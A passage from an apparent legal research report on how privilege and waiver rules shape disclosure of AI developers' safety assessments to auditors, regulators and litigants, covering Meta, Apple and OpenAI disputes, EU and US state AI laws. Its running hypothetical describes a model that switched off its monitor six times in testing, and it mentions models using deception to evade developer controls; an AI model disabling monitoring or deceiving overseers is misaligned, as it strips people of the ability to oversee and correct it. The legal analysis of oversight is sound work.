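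Carelessness does not meet these tests because the exception depends on why the client consulted the lawyer. Suppose Larkfield's managers learn of the six failures and ask whether any law requires them to delay the release. The lawyer says no, they release the model, and it harms a customer. Their decision may have been negligent, but they asked for advice to find out what the law allowed. Even a later crime would not be enough by itself. In *In re Sealed Case* (1997), a company executive had allegedly broken campaign finance law soon after the company took legal advice on the subject. The D.C. Circuit held that the timing alone did not show that the company had wanted the advice in order to break the law.

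Advice about past misconduct is also protected, since people who have broken the law need lawyers too. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, writers suing over the use of pirated books to train AI asked for a document under the exception. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused because Meta had created it after the alleged crime was complete. The exception would fit much better if Larkfield's managers knew a test had failed and asked the lawyer to draft a letter telling a regulator it had passed. Even if the lawyer didn't know the letter was false, the managers would have used the lawyer's help to deceive the regulator.

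### Meta's research on teenagers

The dispute closest to internal AI safety research concerned four sets of messages among Meta's researchers. The District of Columbia sued Meta over harm to young users, and Meta produced the messages as evidence. When the District pointed out that they appeared to contain legal advice, Meta claimed they were privileged and demanded them back.

In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams described the four sets of documents she had read. Two passed on advice from Meta's lawyers to remove parts of a study that showed what Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators might use those parts. The third concerned the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned changes to a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure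 to harmful content.

Williams assumed the messages were privileged but held that the crime-fraud exception applied. Under District of Columbia law, the exception also covers other misconduct that is fundamentally inconsistent with a fair adversarial process. Other lawsuits over teenagers' mental health were already under way when the lawyers gave this advice, and she found probable cause to believe that Meta had used it to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether Meta had committed any misconduct.

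In January 2026 two California courts considered the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains the federal court's reasoning. Advice to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly could lose its protection. But the researchers had discussed some of the changes without making them, and Meta still had the versions that predated the lawyers' advice. The judge ordered Meta to produce those versions so the plaintiffs could see what had changed without reading the advice. The plaintiffs could raise the exception again if Meta failed to produce the versions or if they turned out not to exist. Meta had also submitted sworn statements from the employees involved, which Williams had declined to consider.

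The US Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, two business groups, attacked Williams's ruling in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). They argued that companies constantly ask lawyers how to reduce the risk of being sued, and that almost any such advice could be said to "obfuscate" liability. They have a point, since a lawyer can properly tell an engineer not to write "this is negligence" in a bug report, even though this makes a future lawsuit harder to win. But removing a finding from a study is more serious than toning down an engineer's language. The California approach also protects litigants better than it protects the people inside a company who rely on its research. If an executive approves a product after seeing a shortened presentation, an older draft that turns up in court three years later is no help to them.

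Williams's orders still stand. She refused to reconsider them in January 2026, adding that the messages were direct evidence of consumer fraud. In July the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn them, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). To get the exceptional remedy it sought, Meta had to show that the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, so the appeals court did not have to agree with her reasoning to rule against Meta. In the federal litigation in California, the magistrate judge again rejected the crime-fraud argument around the start of June but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the slides, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

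### The states' request in August 2026

By August the states' claims in that litigation had gone to trial in Oakland before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. The states alleged that Meta had hidden the harm its platforms did to young people. They wanted a former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, to testify that Meta's lawyers had pressed him to change his findings. Meta tried to block the testimony as privileged, but Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude all of it. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her view that a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice.

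She also explained that if a researcher writes report A and a lawyer has it changed into report A1, the lawyer's instruction may stay privileged, but the researcher can still testify about what report A contained. The same reasoning would let an engineer at an AI developer describe the first draft of a risk assessment.

On August 24 the states asked her to make Meta review all its privilege claims again. One of Meta's in-house lawyers had described the wrong legal standard, and the states thought it "logically impossible" that the mistake had affected only one document, as Atkins (2026) reported in *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*. The next day, according to Law360's summaries of the case, the head of Instagram testified that he hadn't known until then that in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before he saw it.

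The trial ended on August 26, when Meta agreed to pay 29 states up to $17.1 billion. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day but raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege. The settlement also requires an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" who may speak to the attorneys general, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta and the states agreed to this auditor two days after the states asked the judge for a full review.

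School districts and personal-injury plaintiffs had not settled, and they kept contesting Meta's privilege claims. In September, Gonzalez Rogers ordered Meta to recheck 300 documents after the plaintiffs' lawyers told her about Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation used in privilege logs (Atkins, 2026, *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*). In October, she refused to let Meta use an AI tool to re-review 170,000 documents. Meta then agreed to have a special master, a neutral reviewer working for the court, re-examine potentially thousands of them (Atkins, 2026, *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master*).

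On November 13 the plaintiffs asked for sanctions, alleging that Meta had improperly withheld tens of thousands of documents and produced them only after a court-ordered review (Clough, 2026, *Meta's 'Privilege Abuse' Warrants Sanctions, MDL Judge Told*).

### Epic v. Apple

Gonzalez Rogers had dealt with excessive privilege claims before. In 2021, in a case brought by the games company Epic, she ordered Apple to let app makers direct customers to payment options outside its App Store. Epic later complained that Apple's new fees and rules defeated the order, and she told Apple to produce the documents showing how it had chosen them. Apple withheld tens of thousands of these documents as privileged. After a magistrate judge examined a sample and rejected many of the claims, Apple reviewed the documents again and withdrew a large number of claims.

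In April 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt for violating her 2021 order. She also found that Apple had abused privilege claims to delay the proceedings and obscure its decision-making, and she ordered it to pay for the special masters' review and Epic's legal fees on the issue. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but reversed part of the remedy. Most of the material Apple had to hand over was business planning that had never qualified for privilege. An AI developer's equivalent would be a discussion of whether to release a model, with a lawyer copied in.

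### OpenAI's deleted datasets

OpenAI has been more successful at keeping its lawyers' communications private. An employee downloaded pirated books in 2018, and the company used them to build two datasets for training its models. It deleted the datasets in 2022. When authors sued, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". OpenAI later said that its reasons were privileged, withdrew the earlier statements, and told a company witness not to answer questions about the reasons.

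In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the lawyers' communications about the deletion. She held that OpenAI had waived the privilege by giving a reason for the deletion, by changing its position and by denying that it had wilfully infringed copyright. She treated that denial as a claim to have acted in good faith. At a hearing in January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein called the changes in position "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

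Three weeks later, in *In re OpenAI* (2026), he reversed the order anyway. The statement about non-use had revealed no legal advice, he wrote, and OpenAI had always claimed privilege over its discussions with lawyers. He criticised OpenAI's wording and its instruction to the witness, but did not think that either justified waiver. He also found that OpenAI had not put its beliefs in issue by denying wilfulness, because the authors had to prove wilfulness. To win this last point, OpenAI gave up the right to argue at trial that it had believed its conduct was lawful.

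Stein also agreed with Wang that the crime-fraud exception did not apply. She had read a sample of the communications and pointed out that they came years after the alleged piracy. By then, OpenAI had recovered versions of the datasets and given them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete. The authors can therefore examine much of the deleted data, but not the lawyers' discussions of why OpenAI deleted it.

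### Ways to inspect without disclosure to an opponent

Courts usually use in camera review when there are few documents. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria (2025) told Meta to deliver two paper copies of each disputed document and a flash drive, with the allegedly privileged parts marked. He read 50 documents and rejected the plaintiffs' crime-fraud argument, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta again averts loss of attorney-client privilege on Kadrey's asserted crime-fraud* (2025). The party challenging the privilege is at a disadvantage because it must argue about text it has not seen.

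For larger collections, a court can appoint a special master, often a retired judge or an experienced lawyer, and usually make the parties pay. The prospect of a special master can also push a company to improve its privilege log. In *Affinity Credit Union v. Apple Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Kandis Westmore let the parties request a special master. If they declined, Apple would have 21 days to supply a new log with an entry for every redacted document. A special master with a technical background might be useful in a case about AI tests, because a non-specialist could struggle to tell whether a lawyer or an engineer chose a test.

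Criminal investigators who seize a company's computers often use a filter team, made up of prosecutors and agents who are not working on the case, to go through the files and pass on only what is not privileged. The company has to trust the government lawyers on the filter team not to talk to those on the case. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit stopped a filter team from reviewing a Baltimore law firm's emails, partly because deciding what is privileged is a judge's job. Two years later the Eleventh Circuit approved a version in which the privilege holders' own lawyers reviewed the files first.

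All these reviewers are there to decide whether a document is protected, not whether a safety assessment is correct. A judge could therefore read an alarming memo, find it privileged and return it without telling anyone what it says.

### Misuse and distrust

No judge in these disputes ordered disclosure of genuine legal advice merely because the company had lost credibility. Apple and Meta had to give up documents they had wrongly labelled as privileged, and Apple also had to pay. Gonzalez Rogers criticised Meta's claims but still held that one exhibit was privileged because it consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion, even though the states' lawyers already knew what it said. Williams went further than the other judges because she thought Meta had misused the advice itself.

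A plaintiff suing Larkfield would therefore need evidence that the company used a lawyer to deceive people. Proof that its public summary was false would show only that Larkfield may have deceived them. An employee's message saying "counsel wants us to stick to the main findings" might provide evidence of the lawyer's role and persuade a judge to read the memo.

It is uncertain whether the plaintiff would then see the memo. A judge who agreed with Williams might order Larkfield to disclose the lawyer's suggestion. Larkfield would cite the California rulings and point out that the logs of the twelfth series still exist. But those rulings were mainly about whether Meta had destroyed or concealed evidence, and the plaintiff could reply that the lawyer's suggestion had helped to mislead the public even though Larkfield preserved the logs.

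## Does a developer lose the privilege by showing an assessment to an auditor?

Suppose that before release, Larkfield lets an outside auditor read its whole safety file, including the lawyer's memo. The auditor signs a nondisclosure agreement. Two years later a customer sues, learns about the audit and asks for the memo. Larkfield says the memo is privileged, and the customer replies that Larkfield gave up the privilege by showing the memo to the auditor.

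A judge would first decide whether the memo was ever protected and, if so, by which protection, since a company loses attorney-client privilege much more easily than work-product protection. The judge would then look at who received the memo, whether Larkfield had a choice about sharing it, and what the recipient had promised. The nondisclosure agreement lets Larkfield sue an auditor who leaks, but it doesn't settle the dispute because it doesn't bind the customer.

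### Two rules of waiver

Attorney-client privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly to their lawyers. A client who voluntarily shows a privileged conversation to almost any outsider waives the privilege, even if the outsider keeps it confidential, because the client has ended the secrecy that the privilege protects. Courts make exceptions for people the lawyer needs in order to advise the client, such as an interpreter, and for parties who share a legal interest. An auditor normally fits neither exception. McGuireWoods cites a 2003 ruling that a company waived the privilege by giving its auditor, KPMG, unredacted board minutes.

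Work-product protection has a different purpose, which is to stop one side in a lawsuit from using the other side's preparation. Showing the material to a friendly outsider doesn't defeat that purpose, so a company loses the protection only if it discloses it to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it to one.

The two rules could apply differently to different parts of Larkfield's memo. The paragraphs on how a plaintiff might use the test result may be work product as well as legal advice. The paragraphs on whether a reporting law applies are probably only legal advice, since Larkfield would have needed them even if nobody was likely to sue. After the audit, Larkfield would probably have lost its protection for the paragraphs on the reporting law but could still argue that the rest are protected as work product.

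Larkfield would also worry about losing the privilege for documents that the auditor never saw. For disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a) extends a waiver to other documents only if the waiver was intentional, the documents concern the same subject, and fairness requires considering them together. The rule doesn't cover disclosure to a private auditor, so courts rely on case law. In 1987, after Claus von Bülow's criminal defense lawyer published a book that revealed some of their conversations, the Second Circuit held that von Bülow had waived the privilege only for those conversations.

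Test logs and other ordinary business records were never privileged, so showing them to an auditor cannot waive privilege. A trade secret ordinarily remains one after its owner discloses it under a nondisclosure agreement. The risk of waiving privilege therefore applies to only a few pages of a developer's safety file and is not a reason to withhold all of it.

### The financial auditors

No court appears to have ruled in detail on whether a developer waives privilege by showing an assessment to an independent AI safety auditor. The closest guidance comes from disputes over disclosures to financial auditors, who need to know how much a company might lose in court before they can approve its accounts.

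Boston Scientific, a medical device maker, showed its auditor, Ernst & Young, the minutes of a board committee that dealt with an internal investigation into its heart stents. Medinol, the Israeli company that had licensed the stents to Boston Scientific, was suing it and wanted the minutes. In *Medinol Ltd. v. Boston Scientific Corp* (2002), Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the federal court in Manhattan ordered Boston Scientific to hand them over. He reasoned that a good auditor must be independent of the company and therefore cannot share its interests in a lawsuit. He wrote that the accounting scandals of the time had made that point "crystal clear". He ruled this way even though he accepted that showing the minutes to the auditor might not have made an opponent much more likely to see them.

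That concession is the decision's weak point, because work-product protection is meant to keep material from opponents. Two years later, another judge in the same courthouse, Harold Baer, reached the opposite conclusion. He held that an internal investigation report was still protected after Merrill Lynch gave it to its auditor, according to McGuireWoods' *Southern District Court Holds That Disclosing Work Product to an Auditor* (2004).

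The fullest treatment is *United States of America v. Deloitte LLP* (2010), a D.C. Circuit opinion by Chief Judge David Sentelle. Dow Chemical was in a dispute with the tax authorities over two partnerships. Its auditor, Deloitte, had insisted on seeing a memo and an outside lawyer's tax opinion before it would approve Dow's accounts without reservations. The government argued that Dow had waived protection because Deloitte was a potential adversary and could pass the documents to other adversaries.

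Sentelle rejected both arguments. He reasoned that Deloitte could not be Dow's opponent in the kind of lawsuit the documents discussed, which was a tax dispute with the government. It did not matter that an auditor and its client might one day have a dispute over something else. Deloitte was also unlikely to pass the documents on, because the accountants' professional code forbade it to reveal a client's confidential information. The code made an exception for valid subpoenas, but Deloitte could refuse to comply while Dow went to court to object, which is what happened.

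He also explained how firm a promise of confidentiality must be. In earlier cases, his court had found that a promise to keep material secret "to the extent possible" was too weak, and so was a promise merely to warn the company before releasing it.

Sentelle knew of no earlier appeals court decision on the point. He cited nine trial court decisions that had found no waiver and two, including *Medinol*, that had found one. *Medinol* still has some support. McGuireWoods' *Court Issues a Troubling Decision Dealing with Work Product* reports that Judge Joanna Seybert, of the federal court for the Eastern District of New York, adopted *Medinol*'s approach in January 2010. But in most federal courts, a developer would have the stronger argument against waiver.

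A third document in the Deloitte case was Deloitte's own memo of a meeting at which Dow's lawyers discussed possible litigation. Sentelle held that the lawyers' thoughts could be protected even though an auditor had written them down, and he sent the memo back for the trial judge to read privately. An auditor's own view of a client's accounts gets no such protection. By the same reasoning, an AI reviewer's notes on what a developer's lawyer thought might stay private, but the reviewer's own conclusions about the model would not.

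### How an AI reviewer differs

Unlike Deloitte, an AI evaluator usually has no professional code that forbids disclosure, so its duty of confidentiality must come entirely from the contract. A developer that wants to rely on *Deloitte* should have the evaluator promise to keep the lawyers' material confidential, to tell the developer about any subpoena, and to give it time to object.

The reviewer may also intend to publish its findings, as reviewers under Anthropic's policy do, and an opponent could argue that this makes it a route to adversaries. Sentelle's opinion contains a fair answer, which is that an auditor can give a public opinion without revealing everything it read. A clause letting the reviewer warn the authorities about an urgent danger would be harder to defend. Financial auditors have a somewhat similar duty to report illegal acts. That duty didn't hurt Dow, but only because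 the government could not point to a situation in which Deloitte would have had to reveal the lawyers' work.

Whether a developer keeps work-product protection also depends on who reviews the assessment. A non-profit evaluator is unlikely ever to sue the developer over a harmful model, but a state attorney general might well sue, and so might the government that a federal testing body belongs to. In 1997, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lost work-product protection for documents it had given to the Defense Department's audit agency, because the department was its most likely opponent in a dispute over MIT's expenses.

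MIT also argued that its defence contracts had obliged it to disclose the documents. The First Circuit replied that MIT had made "its own voluntary choice" when it became a defence contractor, according to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*. A developer that has promised outside review in a published policy would find it even harder to claim that it had no choice.

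The recipient of a disclosure can matter more than its form. Cohen & Gresser's *Mom (as Always) Was Right* describes a Florida case in which a company's lawyers gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) detailed oral summaries of their interview notes. A magistrate judge held that this was equivalent to handing over the notes and waived their protection. But he refused to order disclosure of what the same lawyers had told the company's auditor about interviews with 38 witnesses.

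### Showing a document only to the government

Companies under investigation often want to show a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else, which lawyers call selective waiver. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for seven Midwestern and Southern states, accepted selective waiver in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1977), after a company had given its lawyers' report to the SEC in response to a subpoena. The court reasoned, in a single paragraph, that a full waiver might discourage companies from hiring outside lawyers to investigate wrongdoing.

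Almost every other federal appeals court to consider the idea has rejected it. In *In re Qwest* (2006), the SEC and the Justice Department were investigating the telephone company Qwest's business practices. Qwest gave them more than 220,000 pages of protected material under written confidentiality agreements and withheld another 390,000. Shareholders suing Qwest then asked for what the agencies had received, and the Tenth Circuit refused to block an order to produce it.

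The agreements did little to help Qwest's case because they let the agencies use the documents in any way that furthered the agencies' duties. The Justice Department had already introduced some of them as evidence in a criminal trial, and it kept no special records of where the rest had gone. The court also saw no proof that companies would stop cooperating without selective waiver, since Qwest had cooperated despite knowing about the shareholders' suit and the earlier rulings. And the court feared that employees would be less open with company lawyers if their employer could share what they said with the government and still keep the privilege against everyone else.

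Judge Danny Boggs, dissenting in a similar Sixth Circuit case, argued that if showing privileged material to the government makes it available to everyone, companies will often refuse to show it, and private plaintiffs will gain nothing. His argument seems stronger for voluntary safety reviews than for criminal investigations. Qwest had a strong reason to cooperate because prosecutors could charge it. A developer that turns away a safety reviewer may face no penalty, so evidence that companies cooperate despite the risk to privilege is a weak guide to what the developer would do.

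The Ninth Circuit followed the majority in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), which arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. A lawyer had taken documents from the files of Marc Toberoff, whose company was in business with the heirs of the character's creators. Toberoff asked prosecutors to investigate and gave them the documents under a grand jury subpoena. The prosecutors had promised in a letter not to give the documents to private parties unless a law or court order required it, according to Justia's *Pacific Pictures Corp., et al. v. USDC-CALA* (2012). The court held that the publisher DC Comics could still have the documents, because the letter came long after the legal advice and so could not have encouraged anyone to be frank with a lawyer.

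The court left one exception, for involuntary disclosure, which does not automatically waive the privilege. Toberoff could not use it because he had invited the subpoena, faced no charges and had not even redacted the privileged parts. *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Steskal, 2012) contrasts this with a 2008 California appeals decision, which held that the threat of indictment can be more coercive than a court order and that a company that gives in to such a threat keeps its privilege. A developer that receives a subpoena should therefore object and produce privileged pages only under compulsion, because handing them over to show goodwill will probably waive the privilege.

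Work-product protection is slightly more likely to survive disclosure. In 1993, the Second Circuit declined to rule that every voluntary disclosure to the government waives the protection, and it mentioned explicit confidentiality agreements as a possible exception.

### Using a test as both sword and shield

A company can also lose protection by relying on a document in court, even if it never shows the document to an outsider. Judges will not let a party use part of its privileged material to prove its case and then claim privilege to block questions about the rest.

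Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. After they filed the suit, investigators and some of the publishers' witnesses prompted Claude to see what it would produce, and the publishers planned to use the results as evidence. In December 2025 a federal court in California accepted that the prompts were work product, because they showed how the lawyers thought the model should be prompted. But *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) explains that the publishers still had to hand over every prompt and output from the investigation, including the unsuccessful attempts. The court wrote, "If you're supplying the numerator, the other side is entitled to discover the denominator." Prompts that the lawyers had written but no witness had used stayed private.

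The ruling concerned tests run by a developer's opponents, but the same reasoning would apply to the developer. If Larkfield told a jury that its model had behaved well in eleven series of trials, the customer could demand the results of the twelfth. If it called the outside auditor to testify that its safety file was sound, the customer would ask for whatever the auditor had relied on. Workday avoided this problem by not arguing in court that its bias tests had cleared its software. Larkfield could do the same, but it could not then use a favourable privileged assessment in court.

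### Anthropic's footnote

Anthropic allows for the risk of waiver in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 8, 2026. In a footnote, it reserves the right to redact information from what outside reviewers see "if sharing it would endanger our legal right to treat it as confidential". It calls this "an uncommon situation" and says it would not redact something merely because it is sensitive or might leak.

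Privilege is the most natural example, although the footnote doesn't mention it. Sharing a trade secret under a nondisclosure agreement doesn't normally end the owner's rights, but sharing legal advice with an independent reviewer normally waives the privilege. On that reading, Anthropic could remove a paragraph of legal advice but not an embarrassing test result. This would also explain why Anthropic expects few such cases, since a risk report is mainly a technical document.

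The footnote leaves the decision to Anthropic. A reviewer who found a paragraph missing could not tell whether it contained legal advice or an awkward fact in a lawyer's email. Anthropic could reduce that doubt by giving the reviewer an entry for each missing passage, like those in a privilege log.

### Keeping legal advice in a separate file

The simplest remedy is to put the facts and the legal advice in separate documents. Larkfield would give its auditor the list of tests, the logs and the engineers' analysis, but not the lawyer's memo. If a document mixes the two, Larkfield could redact the advice before the auditor sees it. This takes little work and doesn't depend on how a court later reads *Deloitte*.

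Separating the documents works only if the people who do it don't file awkward facts with the lawyer's papers. It also hides the lawyer's suggestion that Larkfield "focus on the main findings", which would interest an auditor examining how the company makes decisions. The auditor could still spot the omission from the list of tests and ask the managers to explain it.

### Hiring the reviewer through counsel

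*United States v. Kovel* (1961) concerned an accountant who worked for a tax law firm. The Second Circuit held that a client's conversations with him could be privileged if he was helping the lawyer understand the client's affairs, much as an interpreter would. A developer's lawyers could hire an AI evaluator on similar terms, and might well need one to explain test results.

But this arrangement gives up much of what makes an outside review useful. The evaluator would work for the developer's lawyers, who would decide what it examined and who read its findings. The developer could keep a bad report private, and publishing a good one would put the privilege at risk. In *Medinol*, Hellerstein likewise distinguished an accountant who helps the lawyers, and is on the client's side, from an independent auditor, who owes loyalty to investors and the public. Under its policy, Anthropic should choose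 reviewers who have reasons to be candid and don't depend entirely on its business, and an evaluator working for its lawyers would meet that standard poorly.

Courts may also reject the arrangement if the lawyers' involvement is only a formality, as Capital One found when its lawyers took over an existing contract with a security firm. A developer that wants both kinds of help should hire two evaluators, one to advise the lawyers in private and another to receive the factual file and remain free to publish.

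### Court orders under Rule 502(d)

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d), a federal court can order that a disclosure connected with a case before it does not waive privilege. The order also protects the developer in every other federal or state proceeding, even against people who were not parties to the first case. Under Rule 502(e), a private agreement binds only those who sign it unless a court makes it part of an order.

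The rule would help if the customer's lawsuit were already under way and the judge wanted an outside expert to examine Larkfield's files. It would not help with a review before release, because there is usually no lawsuit at that stage and so no judge to issue an order. It is less clear whether the rule would cover an auditor appointed under a settlement, such as the one Meta accepted in August 2026. The appointment comes out of litigation, but an opponent could argue that documents shown to the auditor years later have little connection with a pending case. Even if a judge does issue an order, foreign courts don't have to honour it.

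### A statute modelled on bank supervision

Congress has solved the problem for banks. Under a 2006 statute, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives information to its supervisors keeps any privilege it could claim against everyone else. The statute did not originally cover the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a newer regulator. The CFPB's *Confidential Treatment of Privileged Information* (2012) established a rule to the same effect, and Congress added the CFPB to the statute that December.

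The statute protects a bank that shares privileged material, but it is unclear on whether supervisors can demand it. The bank regulators say they can, because the law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs. Seven large law firms disagree in *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* (Cleary Gottlieb et al.). They point out that the Supreme Court requires Congress to speak clearly before a statute overrides a long-established privilege, and that the Federal Reserve once said the courts would have to decide. They also note that the Justice Department and the SEC do their work without this power by asking for the facts and not the legal advice.

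If Congress wrote a similar law for AI, it would have to settle that dispute in the text. It would also have to name private reviewers if it wanted to protect disclosures to them, because the banking statute covers only public authorities. Congress would also have to decide whether a regulator could use a lawyer's memo against the developer that supplied it. The banking statute preserves the privilege against outsiders but not against the agency that receives the document, and a developer's lawyers would consider that before agreeing to share anything.

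A law that prevented waiver but gave no power to compel disclosure would do little harm to injured customers. They could still obtain the test logs, and without the law the developer would probably have withheld its legal advice from both them and the reviewer. The benefit to safety might also be small, because a reviewer can usually judge a model without reading the lawyers' advice about it.

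## What do AI laws and bills let regulators and auditors see?

No major AI law in force lets a developer show a regulator its lawyers' advice without losing privilege, as American banks can. Lawmakers have mostly asked developers for technical facts instead. In the European Union, officials can demand further documents and test the model themselves. Under American state laws, officials mostly see only what the developer writes for them.

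### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission oversees general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 91 lets the Commission ask a developer for the technical documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance, even if it doesn't suspect a violation. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. A developer that sends incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

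Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model when the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Such an investigation would typically follow a "qualified alert", which a panel of independent scientists can issue if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, but the office can investigate without one. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. If Larkfield sold its model in Europe, the office could rerun the twelfth series of trials instead of arguing about Larkfield's summary of them.

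Under Article 93, the Commission can then order the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In spring 2026, EU lawmakers were negotiating delays to other parts of the Act. The Framework (2026) gives proposed new dates of December 2027 and August 2028 for the rules on high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. These dates do not apply to the powers in Articles 91 to 93.

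Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only what they strictly need. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention legal privilege. A developer would probably argue that lawyers' advice is protected because the EU's Court of Justice derived that protection from principles common to the member states. But if the limits in *Akzo Nobel* applied, a memo from the developer's in-house counsel would be unprotected.

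### The EU's Code of Practice

Developers can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. A signatory gives the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory may redact the office's copy only where national security law requires it, while the public gets at most a summary.

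The Code also requires developers to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model or the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

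The second exception could matter a good deal, because an evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, secure systems, and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. Few organisations are likely to meet all these conditions for biological weapons, for example. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model for research. A developer can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

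### California

American states have asked for less. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable for some harms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that by July 2025 the main state bills had shifted from liability towards transparency, and that those in California, New York and Michigan all required developers to publish their safety protocols.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders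 were involved in them.

A developer may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act doesn't give officials a standing right to inspect that version, although the attorney general could seek it by subpoena.

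California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of report. Large developers send a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law.

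The state laws define an incident narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that they generally require actual harm, such as an injury, though they also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. California's deception clause excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, so Larkfield would not have to report that its model switched off the monitor six times in testing. Even the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, would probably have counted only if it met the deception clause.

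Larkfield might still be liable for its public summary. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can enforce this rule, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they alert the attorney general, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Larkfield's head of testing could tell the attorney general about the missing twelfth series. But an employee normally can't waive privilege over the lawyer's memo, because the privilege belongs to the company.

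### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to SB 53. They also limited its main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, assess the large developers and publish its own annual report. New York's general records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets. Like California's act, RAISE requires developers to describe risks and incidents, which they can do without handing over legal advice.

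In 2026 Illinois went further and required outside audits. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) called the state's law, SB 315, the strongest AI accountability framework in the country. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, large developers will need an independent compliance audit every year from 2028. SB 315 is the only one of the four state laws Tam summarises that includes an audit. Connecticut's law is narrower and concentrates on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

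Auditing compliance is easier than judging whether a model is safe. The auditor compares what the company did with what the law and the company's published commitments require. This takes test records, dates, approvals and interviews with staff, but rarely the company's legal advice. If Larkfield had promised to test for interference with monitoring and to report the results, an auditor could find the breach from the list of tests alone. But Larkfield might pass the audit without running such a test if it had never promised one.

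Similar bills have failed in other states. In early 2026, a Utah bill that would have required published safety plans and incident reports unanimously passed a state House committee. The White House then called it "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but its members have made three serious proposals. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and license private "independent verification organisations" to examine the largest developers.

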